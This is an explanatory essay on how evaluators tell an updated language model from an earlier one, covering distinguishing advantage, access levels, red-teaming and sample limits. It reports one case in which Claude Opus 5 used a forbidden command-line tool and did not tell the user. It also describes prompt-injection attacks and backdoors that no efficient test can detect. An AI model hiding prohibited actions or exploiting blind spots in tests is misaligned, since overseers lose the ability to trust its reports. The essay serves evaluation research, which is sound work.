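# Ranking the tests that tell two language models apart, from fixed prompts to fine-tuning

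## What it means to tell two language models apart

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, trains it further to follow instructions, and releases it as a chatbot or as part of other software. Developers replace these models every few months, and before each release someone has to decide how much checking the new version needs. A full safety review takes a lot of expert time. The obvious shortcut is to argue that the new version is close enough to one that has already passed review for most of the old findings to stand. The strength of that argument depends on how hard anyone has tried to tell the two versions apart.

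Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results released with the model in July 2026, describes two models that performed about the same on one kind of test and very differently on another. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic ran only automated tests. It skipped expert red-teaming (people attacking the model to bring out dangerous behaviour) and trials with human participants, on the grounds that Opus 5 was no more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which it had already assessed. The automated scores alone could not support that judgement, because Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better (on a set of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56). Anthropic relied instead on a few protein-design runs. Mythos 5 produced all 30 designs required, while one run of an early Opus 5 snapshot produced 17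 and another produced none. Three runs are weak evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale.

Claims of this kind are common. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as less capable than some others in the company's range. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) makes a weaker claim, about safeguards rather than the model itself. It states that the approach for GPT-5.2 is largely the one OpenAI described for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Medical-device rules and the EU's code for AI developers have their own versions of the idea. Each case involves a *reference model*, the version someone has already assessed, and an *updated model*, the version awaiting a decision.

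### What a model puts out

A model handles text in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or a piece of one. It uses the text so far to compute a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the logit and *T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. Software then draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

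A language model outputs a probability distribution, and each answer is a sample from it, so it is normal for one model to answer the same prompt in two different ways. Answers can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the likeliest token. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He gave an open model from the Qwen family the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers varied because a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds, so a different order can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. When He used code that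 keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. A mismatch between single answers from two models is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes from those weights and its input text, so they change with every prompt. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a bit further, typically on a small set of examples, which changes how it behaves from then on. A variant called LoRA needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

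### The distinguishing game

Cryptographers judge a cipher by asking whether an attacker could tell apart two things that ought to look alike. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, carries that question over to pairs of language models. Hasan's interest is distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", but the game works for any pair. With a reference model and an updated model it goes like this:

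1. A referee tosses a coin, keeps the result hidden, and connects the tester to the old model or the new one accordingly.
2. The tester sends prompts, up to some agreed number, and reads the answers. The tester may write all the prompts beforehand or choose each one after seeing the last reply.
3. The tester guesses which model was on the line.

The tester can be a person, a program or a statistical formula. Whatever it is, it counts as a *distinguisher*, D for short, and its score is the *distinguishing advantage*:

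advantage = |Pr[D says "new" given the new model] − Pr[D says "new" given the old model]|

This is the standard quantity in cryptography, and *Lecture Notes on Indistinguishability* (Reyzin, 2019) gives it in the same form. It ranges from 0 for blind guessing to 1 for certainty. A distinguisher that always outputs "new" is right whenever the new model is answering, but the subtraction makes its advantage 1 − 1 = 0.

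Anthropic sent harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages to Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and found that 96.34% of Opus 5's responses were harmless, compared with 97.46% of Opus 4.8's. Suppose D sends one request from that set and outputs "new" if the response is harmful. It then outputs "new" with probability 0.0366 for Opus 5 and 0.0254 for Opus 4.8, so its advantage is 0.0112. Since the coin is fair, D is right with probability one half plus half the advantage, or 50.56%, which is barely better than chance. If D instead sends 1,000 such requests and outputs "new" when 31 or more responses are harmful, it should get about 37 harmful responses from Opus 5 and about 25 from Opus 4.8. Its advantage then rises to roughly 0.7, assuming the responses are independent.

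Only the number of questions changed between those two calculations. When every conversation began with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) from Anthropic's own chat product, the two harmless rates were 98.54% and 98.79%, and the one-question advantage dropped to 0.0025, barely more than the two margins of error added together. An advantage therefore depends on the tester, the number of questions and the setting, as well as on the pair of models.

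Hasan reports advantage as the distance of the success rate from one half, so those figures need doubling to match the definition above. In one experiment, a judge model read two answers to the same prompt and guessed which was the teacher's. Hasan kept only the cases where the judge made the same guess with the order of the answers reversed. After doubling, the judge's advantage was 0.32 against an untrained student and 0.16 against a student trained on the teacher's answers, so training made the student harder to tell from the teacher, but still possible to detect.

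A failed attempt to tell two models apart doesn't prove that they are indistinguishable, because indistinguishability is a claim about every distinguisher in a class. LibreTexts' *Indistinguishability*, a chapter of an open cryptography textbook, makes this point with an example in which the obvious distinguisher has a negligible advantage. Hasan's results include a real case, in which two text classifiers, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, got the same prompts and answers and had to separate a distilled Llama student from its teacher. RoBERTa was right 49.9% of the time, which is chance, so anyone who had run only that classifier would have reported that the two models were indistinguishable. DistilBERT was right 54.5% of the time, an advantage of 0.09.

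Requiring every possible distinguisher to fail is too strict. Reyzin shows that for a deterministic cipher whose key is less than half as long as the message, a tester with unlimited time can reach an advantage of 1 by listing every possible ciphertext. He concludes that a sensible definition must limit running time and allow a small advantage. Language models need similar limits, since a tester who can draw enough samples will eventually distinguish any two models whose probabilities differ at all. Hasan therefore qualifies any claim of indistinguishability with the largest advantage allowed, the number of queries, the computing budget and the class of testers. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) limits the text the distinguisher may see to a prefix and the next *k* tokens. Without any such limits, a claim that two models are "equivalent" has no definite meaning.

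### Five levels of test

The tests that developers and auditors actually run fall into five rough levels.

In a fixed-prompt test, the tester writes a list of inputs before seeing the updated model and doesn't change it afterwards. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had models continue 25 Wikipedia snippets, each 100 characters long, for up to 50 tokens, and compared the continuations statistically with the reference model's. With an average of ten samples per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, their best test detected altered copies (some with weights stored at lower precision, some with a hidden watermark in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate gives an advantage of about 0.72.

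In *adaptive querying*, each input depends on earlier answers. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, policy experts describe an imaginary user with certain aims and tactics, and an older Claude model writes that user's side of the conversation. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 had the same harmless rate on single prompts, 99.28%. Over whole conversations, Opus 5 behaved appropriately 69% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 61% of the time. The margins of error are 9 and 10 points, so the gap may be noise, but the single-prompt results showed neither a gap nor how often both models go wrong in longer conversations.

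In automated red-teaming, a program, usually another language model, searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour. Anthropic used Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan, to test prompt injection, which hides an instruction in material the model reads during a task. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.56% on Opus 5, with both models reasoning at length before acting. Shade's attacks had been refined on earlier models, which may make Opus 5 look more resistant than it is. Anthropic says it tests this way because a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

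Access to logits or activations can reveal differences between two models that give the same answer. For example, both may answer "no" to a question at temperature 0, but one assigns that answer a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.55. Activations can provide further evidence. In one incident, Opus 5 fetched a web page with a command-line tool that its instructions prohibited, and did not tell the user. Anthropic ran the activations through a tool that renders them as text, and the readouts referred to how a grader might see the action and included the words "deceptive" and "dishonest". How far to trust such readouts is open to question, but they are evidence that the answer alone did not contain.

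In a fine-tuning test, the tester trains the model further and tests the result. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), this helps to bring out latent harmful behaviour and so gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. A similar method is to test the "helpful-only" version that Anthropic keeps of each model, in which the training against harmful requests is reduced or left out. The finished versions of Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 refused to run a simulated voter-suppression campaign on social media, while the helpful-only versions scored medians of 23.5 and 21.0 out of 32, respectively. A tester with only the finished models would have recorded two refusals and found no difference between them.

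This list isn't a single scale, because it mixes *access* (what the tester may see or change) with *effort* (how hard the tester searches). Fixed prompts, adaptive querying and automated red-teaming can all use the same text-in, text-out access, but they differ in effort. Logit access, activation access and fine-tuning are permissions, which testers can use well or badly. An auditor who spends an afternoon with the weights may well find less than a red-teaming program that makes thousands of attempts through the public interface. More access can't hurt an ideal tester, who could always ignore the extra, but real testers have limited time.

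The usual terms describe only access to a model. Black-box access provides only outputs, grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as token probabilities, and white-box access provides the weights and everything computed from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats each level as including the one before, and puts access to things like source code and training data in a separate "outside-the-box" category. Fine-tuning fits these levels badly. *Expanding External Access* mentions it under white-box access in one place and under grey-box access in another, and both make sense, because a developer can let an outsider submit training examples and test the resulting model without handing over the weights.

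### Which differences matter

If a developer claims that an update changed nothing, for example that it only moved the model to new servers, any reliable difference a distinguisher finds refutes the claim. The approver should then send the update back for full review. For an ordinary update, finding a difference isn't enough reason to do so, because every real update is meant to differ from its predecessor.

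In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) argue that a test of whether two models differ at all rejects every useful update. Even small updates can be detectable. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code for a single pass of 42 small steps, and their Wikipedia test detected the change more than half the time, though its prompts had nothing to do with code. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) followed five version changes in models that score essays, and all five changed how severely the models marked. Even an unchanged model can fail a naive version of such a test. When Usama and Qadir re-ran an unchanged model on open-ended chat with requests grouped into different batches, the substance of 11–21% of the responses changed.

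Loosening the tolerance doesn't fix the bare test. One of Usama and Qadir's updates was meant to change a policy that applied to 8.9% of the traffic, and it changed 23.7% of the decisions there. Those changes alone make up 2.1% of all decisions, so a 1% cap on overall disagreement would reject the update even if it changed nothing else. A cap loose enough to accept it would also accept a fair amount of unintended change. Usama and Qadir propose that the developer declare, before training, the region of inputs where behaviour is supposed to change, and then count only the changes outside it, which they call leakage. The order matters because a developer who could choose the region afterwards would choose one that covered whatever had changed.

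Measured that way, ordinary updates mostly change decisions outside their target. The LoRA updates tested each targeted a subject area or a policy, but only about 7–36% of the decisions they changed lay inside the declared region. One medical update changed 9.9% of the answers outside medicine while raising accuracy there by 1.1 points, so an approver looking at average scores would have seen a small improvement.

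A declared region marks where change is welcome, but not which changes affect safety. For that, Hasan offers a second version of the game, in which the tester sees only a label for each answer, such as whether the model refused or gave a medical warning. Two models can be easy to tell apart by their wording but impossible to tell apart by their refusals. The reverse is also possible, and should worry an approver more. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends that the tests a company re-runs after each update look for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of sensitive data, and ignore mere rewording.

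Comparing labels also misses some changes. *RADE* (2026) proposes tracking how often two versions choose different kinds of outcome (answer, abstain, escalate, act), and acknowledges that this measure misses differences in content when both versions answer. Someone has to choose the labels, so a harmful change that nobody thought to label will go undetected. This is the best argument for keeping some tests that only detect whether two models differ. Their results are poor grounds for rejecting an update, but they can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for.

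A change that is relevant to safety may be an improvement, as with Opus 5 and prompt injection. In the essay-scoring study, agreement between raters rose in two of the five version changes, fell in two and was unclear in one. An average can also hide changes in both directions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which occur even when the overall score improves. On tests of dangerous abilities, such as those virology questions, a higher score is the worse outcome.

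The approver mostly wants to know whether the updated model is worse than the old one by more than some tolerance, in a way that matters. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare two rules for deciding this. The first releases the update unless the data show harm, and the second releases it only if the data show that any loss is within tolerance. If the update's true score is 0.20 below the old model's, the tolerance is 0.05 and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10, the first rule releases the update about 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time. Under the first rule, a noisier measurement also makes a bad update more likely to pass. In one simulation with 32 categories of task, where a single category fell just beyond the tolerance, the first rule released the update in 99.7% of trials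 and the second in 2.6%.

When a distinguisher finds no difference between two models, it shows only that no harm was detected, which satisfies the lenient rule but not the strict one. Weaker distinguishers find no difference more often, and the developer often chooses the distinguisher, so the lenient rule creates an incentive to choose a weak one. The strict rule removes this incentive by requiring proof that nothing has got worse, but that proof requires large enough samples. When Zhang and colleagues applied the strict rule to a small public data set of digits, the samples were too small to provide this proof, so the rule kept the old model in every run, even after extra training had raised average accuracy.

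## What theory says about ranking the tests

A developer who picks the test has a reason to pick a weak one, so an approver needs a way to tell which tests are weaker. Track records alone aren't enough, because a fixed prompt set may happen to catch a change that a team with access to the weights misses, and the reverse may happen with the next update. A ranking that holds for every pair of models has to be based on what each kind of access allows a tester to do.

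### Ranking tests by what they can imitate

Access level B is *at least as strong as* level A if anyone with B's access can run every test that A's access allows. Adaptive querying is at least as strong as a fixed prompt set, because a tester who can choose each prompt after reading the last answer can also ignore the answers and work through a list. Access to logits is at least as strong as access to text, because a tester can turn the logits into probabilities and sample tokens from them. This ranking is called the simulation order because the stronger tester can simulate the weaker one.

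*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) ranks tests this way for programs that predict things like a patient's chance of surviving five years. The distinguisher is a medical board that receives patients' files with outcomes attached and has to work out whether the outcomes really happened or came from the program's predictions. At the first of four levels, the board sees only the files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient. At the third, it can also query the program about any patient, and at the fourth, it can read the code. A board with the code can run the program to get any prediction a weaker test needs, so it can carry out every test from the other three levels.

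The best achievable advantage therefore can't fall as access grows. If the best test at level A has an advantage of 0.3, a tester at level B can run the same test, so the best test at level B has an advantage of at least 0.3. Cryptographers routinely rely on this. *A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography* (Karpman, 2023) includes a proof in which the distinguisher receives the secret key after finishing its queries, which simplifies the calculation and can't lower an optimal distinguisher's advantage.

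Dwork and colleagues show that a board that can query a program can be much harder to fool than one that sees only samples. With only samples, a program that fools a whole class of tests need not be much bigger than the tests themselves, but when the board can query the program, fooling it may take a program enormously larger than any of the tests, assuming that a well-studied counting problem is as hard as it looks. They conclude that auditors should have at least query access, since it lets them run much stronger tests with the same computing power. Their result compares a program with reality rather than one model with another, so it supports the ranking of tests for updates only by analogy.

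### Why the tests don't form a ladder

Automated red-teaming doesn't get a rung of its own in this order, because it differs from adaptive querying only in effort.

Above text-only access, the order branches. Suppose one developer offers a fine-tuning service, which accepts training examples and returns a model to chat with but hides its activations. Another lets testers read activations but not train anything. Both arrangements cover text-only testing, and neither can imitate the other. Two toy networks show why:

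- Take a network and shuffle the hidden units within a layer, moving each unit's connections along with it. The outputs stay the same for every input, and standard training changes the original and the shuffled copy in matching ways, so the fine-tuning service gives no clue which one is behind it. A tester who reads activations sees at once that the numbers come in a different order.
- Take a network with a hidden unit that outputs zero for every possible input. The weights leading out of that unit only ever multiply zero, so two networks can differ in those weights and still have identical outputs and activations on everything. Training that shifts the earlier layers can switch the unit on, and from then on the two networks behave differently.

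The second case is artificial, but models with matching outputs that relearn a skill at different speeds are a realistic relative of it.

Someone who holds the weights has both permissions, because they can run the model, read every activation and train it further. But they can't reproduce a test of a whole deployed product from the weights alone, because the product also includes filters, standing instructions and other software around the model.

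Cryptographers ran into the same kind of branching. In their standard game an attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one of them (the challenge) and guesses which it is. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, rank three attackers by access:

1. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can encrypt any message.
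2. In a non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also have ciphertexts decrypted, but only until the challenge arrives.
3. In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, the decryptions continue after the challenge arrives, and only the challenge itself is off limits.

Each attacker can do everything the previous one could, so a cipher that withstands the third withstands all three. Adding a second goal, non-malleability, makes the order branch. A cipher is non-malleable if an attacker can't turn one ciphertext into another whose message is related to the first one's, for example larger by one. Two goals and three attacks make six definitions of security. Hiding messages from the second attacker doesn't imply non-malleability against the first, or vice versa. But hiding messages from the third attacker implies all five other definitions, so Bellare and colleagues didn't have to choose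 between the branches. They recommend treating the third attack, the adaptive one, as the standard chosen-ciphertext attack.

Someone who can't demand the top level has a harder problem, because weaker tests may not substitute for one another. In *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Phan and Pointcheval (2004) count the decryptions an attacker gets before and after the challenge. They prove that extra decryptions in one period, however many, can't make up for losing one in the other, provided that ciphers secure against the adaptive attack exist. A cipher can even withstand an attacker who has only the early decryptions and another who has only the late ones, but fail against an attacker who has both. By analogy, an update might pass one team's activation test and another team's fine-tuning test, but fail when a single team fine-tunes the model and then reads its activations.

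### What a sample can reveal

Whatever the access, there is a ceiling on what a tester can learn from a given amount of data. Let P(x) be the probability that the reference model gives answer x to some prompt, and Q(x) the probability that the updated model does. The *total variation distance* between the two is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

with the sum running over all possible answers. Karpman proves that no distinguisher who sees one answer can have an advantage greater than this distance. One distinguisher reaches it exactly, by guessing "new" whenever the answer is likelier under Q than under P.

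The earlier pair of models answer "no" with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.55. If they otherwise answer "yes", the distance between them is ½(0.44 + 0.44) = 0.44, so a tester who draws one answer has an advantage of at most 0.44. At temperature 0 both models always answer "no", so the advantage is 0. A tester who can read the probability of "no" has an advantage of 1. But the best rule requires complete knowledge of both distributions, which Karpman notes is seldom available. A language model can produce far too many long answers to list.

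Taking more samples can make two models easier to tell apart, but the gain is limited. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows that if the distance between two models is *t* for one sample, it is at most 1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ for *n* independent samples, which is never more than *n* times *t*. The proof draws the two models' answers in pairs, arranged so that each pair matches with probability 1 − *t*. All *n* pairs match with probability (1 − *t*)ⁿ, and when they do, the answers give the tester no way to tell the models apart.

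This ceiling is often far above the advantage a tester can get. In the comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 on harmful requests, one request gave an advantage of 0.0112. For 1,000 requests, the formula would allow an advantage of 0.99999, but the actual advantage was roughly 0.7. Both models sometimes respond harmfully, so a single harmful response is weak evidence about which model it came from.

How fast evidence builds up depends on the kind of difference as well as its size. Suppose the one-sample distance is 0.0001. If, on 1 prompt in 10,000, the updated model gives an answer the old model never would, a tester needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing such an answer. If instead a common answer has gone from 50% of responses to 50.01%, a tester needs about 270 million samples to identify the model correctly 95% of the time, whichever model is answering.

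*Bit Security* (Micciancio and Schultz-Wu, 2024) analyses a measure that separates these cases by letting the tester answer "don't know". If *c* is the probability of a correct verdict and *w* the probability of a wrong one, the score is (*c* − *w*)²/(*c* + *w*). The number of repetitions a tester needs is roughly proportional to one over that score. A tester who says "don't know" unless the rare, unmistakable answer appears has *c* = 0.00005 and *w* = 0, and so scores 0.00005. A tester who has to guess every time, with the same advantage of 0.0001, scores 0.00000001. An approver who is told only that a test has a small one-shot advantage therefore doesn't know whether repeating it is practical.

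### Finding a rare difference

Suppose an update differs from its reference model on 1 prompt in 10,000, and the tester will recognise the difference on sight. A tester who tries 1,000 random prompts will miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. In general, if a fraction ε of prompts shows the difference, a tester who accepts a probability η of missing it needs about ln(1/η)/ε random prompts. In this example, a 95% chance of detection requires about 30,000 prompts, and a 99% chance about 46,000. The difference would appear about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million similar prompts daily.

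Srivastava's main worry is that users' prompts may not resemble the tester's. One of his examples is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time. Suppose the affected model always causes harm on the affected inputs and never on others, while a safe model never causes harm. If the affected inputs make up 1 in 10,000 test prompts but a tenth of real use, the true harm rate is 10% for the affected model and 0 for the safe one. By Srivastava's bound, any method of estimating that rate from 1,000 random test prompts will be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for at least one of the two models.

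A tester can detect a difference with far fewer prompts by searching than by sampling. If the search raises the hit rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, 95% detection takes about 300 prompts instead of 30,000. To guide the search, the tester needs clues, such as a slightly odd answer that suggests a variation to try, or a way to find border inputs, where the reference model's top two answers are nearly tied.

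Sometimes a tester has no clues about where two models differ. Srivastava considers the worst case, in which the affected inputs are scattered so irregularly that every new prompt has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting one, however the tester chooses it. Then 1,000 adaptive queries find the difference at most 10% of the time, which is hardly better than random sampling. Karpman gives a starker case for fixed lists, with two functions that differ on only one input. A list has an advantage of 1 if it includes that input and 0 if it doesn't, however long it is.

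### When one answer points to the next question

Adaptive querying helps most when an answer helps the tester choose the next question. In a small example from Karpman, a box answers yes or no to three questions, A, B and C. With the first kind of box, all eight patterns of answers are equally likely. The second kind uses only four, again equally likely: no-no-yes, no-yes-yes, yes-yes-no and yes-yes-yes. A tester who chooses two questions in advance can get an advantage of at most 1/4. The tester does better by asking A first, then C if the answer was no or B if it was yes. The second kind of box always answers yes to that follow-up, while the first kind does so half the time, so the advantage is 1/2, the same as from asking all three questions.

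Adaptive queries can have an advantage of 1 where a fixed list has almost none. For example, a customer-service model might make up a random 20-letter booking reference at the start of every conversation. The old and new versions behave identically until the customer sends the reference back, and then only the new version misbehaves. Two adaptive queries tell them apart with an advantage of 1, one to get the reference and one to send it back. With a fixed list, the tester has to guess the reference before the model makes it up. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible references, so even a million guesses would include the right one with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³.

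A fixed list of queries can always imitate an adaptive tester by preparing for every possible answer, but the list may have to be very long. *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (Canonne and Gur, 2017) gives a limit of *R*^*q* fixed queries to replace *q* adaptive ones, where *R* is the number of possible answers to each. Fewer are enough, because the answer to the last question needs no follow-up. Ten yes-or-no questions take at most 1,023 fixed queries, which is manageable. Three questions with 1,000 possible answers each could take just over a million: one first question, up to 1,000 second questions and up to a million third questions. A language model has vastly more than 1,000 possible answers to most prompts.

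Canonne and Gur also ask how much adaptivity a tester needs. They let the tester send queries in batches, with each batch depending on the answers to earlier ones. Their main theorem builds on a problem involving a list of *n* numbers, each of which gives the position of the next number to read. The task is to find out whether the number reached after *k* jumps is even. For the property they construct from this problem, a tester with *k* rounds of adaptation needs roughly *k* queries, while a tester with *k* − 1 rounds needs a number of queries proportional to *n*.

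This property is "arguably contrived", as they acknowledge. For a more natural problem, detecting cycles of a given length in a network, they prove a smaller but still large gap, with the number of queries rising from a constant to at least roughly the square root of the network's size. For some other problems adaptivity doesn't help at all, and for a large family of problems the number of fixed queries needed is at most about the square of the number of adaptive ones (100 adaptive queries might replace 10,000 fixed ones). Fixed lists also have the practical advantage that a tester can send all the queries at once. How much adaptive querying adds for language models depends on whether the effects of real updates form a trail, where each answer helps locate the next difference, or are scattered.

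### Small steps that add up

Approvers usually compare an update with the version just before it. Over a series of updates, that leaves room for drift. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that some distinguisher says "new" when version *i* is answering. The total change from version 0 to version 20 is the sum of the 20 changes along the way, so by the triangle inequality

|*p*₂₀ − *p*₀| ≤ |*p*₁ − *p*₀| + |*p*₂ − *p*₁| + … + |*p*₂₀ − *p*₁₉|.

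Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument. They use it to compare two things through intermediates when a direct comparison is hard. Karpman, for instance, compares a cipher with a random function by comparing each with a random permutation and adding the two advantages.

If each of 20 updates is within an advantage of 0.02 of the one before, the last may be up to 0.4 from the first. In cryptography the steps are usually so small that their sum is small too, but small model updates can add up to a large change. Suppose a model refuses some kind of risky request 70% of the time, and each update lowers that rate by two percentage points, so that after 20 updates it refuses 30% of the time. A tester needs some 6,000 to 7,000 samples to tell neighbouring versions apart with 95% reliability, but only about 15 to tell the first version from the last.

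The 0.4 is an upper bound, since changes in opposite directions cancel. The argument also requires the same class of distinguishers, with the same number of queries, at every step. If the developer rewrites the prompt set for each release, each 0.02 comes from a different test, and their sum doesn't bound the total change. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu show that hybrid arguments also work for a mixed guarantee, under which every distinguisher either takes too many resources to run or has too small an advantage. This guarantee suits auditing, where money and tolerance are both limited. Comparing each update with the original reference model as well as the latest version addresses drift directly, and rules for updates can require this.

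### Differences that no efficient test finds

A tester who has the weights can easily tell two particular models apart by comparing the files. The advantage is 1 even if training changed only one number slightly. A useful white-box test therefore has to address a harder question, such as whether the weights show signs that someone tampered with the training.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) define what it would mean for such a test to fail. In their setting, a customer pays a supplier to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The supplier may plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with the key change the classifier's output by altering the input slightly. The distinguisher receives a model and guesses whether the honest or the backdoored training procedure produced it. Comparing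 files is no longer enough to identify the procedure, because each one can produce many different models.

A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if every efficient distinguisher that can only query the model has a negligible advantage. It is *white-box undetectable* if the same holds for every efficient distinguisher that receives a complete description of the model, including its weights and connections. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a size parameter *n*. "Negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in *n*. In a weaker notion of undetectability, the distinguisher sees only averages, such as the model's mean error. An approver who looks only at benchmark scores is in roughly that position.

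Anyone with a model's weights can simulate query access to it, so a difference that is undetectable with white-box access is also undetectable with black-box access. The reverse doesn't hold, because a backdoor that can't be detected through queries may still be detectable from the weights. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some differences that no efficient test at a given level of access can detect.

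More testing at the same level does not help with those differences, and an approver would need evidence about how the developer trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it followed an agreed procedure correctly. They note that the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and that the approach is much harder to use when the supplier contributes expertise as well as computing power.

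### Auditors with fixed budgets

Definitions based on polynomial time describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, but an auditor has to test one model of a fixed size by a deadline. A test that takes *n*¹⁰ steps counts as efficient and one that takes 2^(*n*/1000) steps does not, even though at *n* = 1,000 the first takes 10³⁰ steps and the second takes two.

Reyzin gives a more exact alternative, in which every distinguisher whose running time plus code size is at most *t* must have an advantage of at most ε. He considers this precision especially important for choosing actual key lengths. Phan and Pointcheval similarly argue for counting queries, since a real attacker may have a limited number and a designer can plan for that limit. An approver would want a similar statement, for example that no tester with 10,000 prompts and a week of computing can get an advantage above 0.02.

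Cryptographers can make such statements because they assume specific problems are hard, usually after many people have tried and failed to solve them. There is no comparable assumption about ordinary updates to language models, so an approver has only the results of the testers who tried to tell the models apart.

A fixed budget can also reverse the ranking, because money spent on a specialist's time with the weights can't also buy prompts through the public interface. Srivastava notes that with inside access, the rarity of the difference matters less and the accuracy of the probe (the tool that reads the model's internals) matters more. No theorem gives that accuracy for a real model, or the hit rate that determines whether a test needs 300 prompts or 30,000. Both depend on how training changes models, so someone has to measure them on real updates.

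## Tests that see only outputs: fixed prompts and chosen prompts

Researchers measure how good a test is by changing a model in a known way and counting how often the test detects the change. They mostly use open models, since anyone can alter their weights. The tests that need the least access use only the text a model returns, which any paying customer can collect.

### Comparing two piles of text

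Gao and colleagues built Model Equality Testing as a two-sample test. The tester collects answers from the old and new models to the same prompts and asks whether one distribution could plausibly have produced both sets. Long answers make this hard because they almost never repeat. With ten samples per prompt, a tester who counted only identical 50-token continuations would find almost no matches within or between the sets, and would learn nothing.

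Partial matches are more informative. Lay two continuations side by side and count the positions where they have the same token. The test then computes the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

MMD = (average match within the old pile) + (average match within the new pile) − 2 × (average match between the piles).

If the two models are the same, the three averages agree apart from chance, and the result is close to zero. Suppose two continuations from the same model match at 12 of their 50 positions on average, and two from different models match at 9. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6 positions. To judge whether 6 is a lot, the tester can pool all the continuations, split them at random into two new groups, recompute the MMD, and repeat this many times. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the models differ, with a false-alarm rate of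 5%.

The rule for comparing two answers (the "kernel") determines which differences the test can detect. This kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose the old model answers "yes yes" or "no no", each half the time, and the new one answers "yes no" or "no yes", also each half the time. Two randomly drawn answers match at one position on average, whichever models they came from, so the MMD is exactly zero, even though a person could tell from a single answer which model wrote it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel can't separate every pair of distributions. They chose it because kernels that can were either slow to compute or weak on small samples.

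Detection rates varied widely around the median of 77.4%. The test detected a watermark and weights stored in 8 or 4 bits well, but it was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues compared 13 models in pairs. The test told every pair apart in every trial, except for pairs within Meta's Llama family. One of the hardest pairs was Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which the test separated only 76% of the time. These are successive versions of one product, so of all the pairs, this one is the most like an ordinary update.

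### Scoring behaviour, with a tolerance

The MMD reacts to any shift in wording, including shifts that don't matter to the tester. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) first scores each answer between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The test then compares the two models' scores and ignores any shift smaller than a tolerance, ε, that the tester sets in advance.

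The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets, prompt by prompt, that the two models' scores differ. A small neural network, φ, learns from the earlier prompts which way to bet. If the old model's answer scores *b* and the new model's scores *b*′, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / exp(ε).

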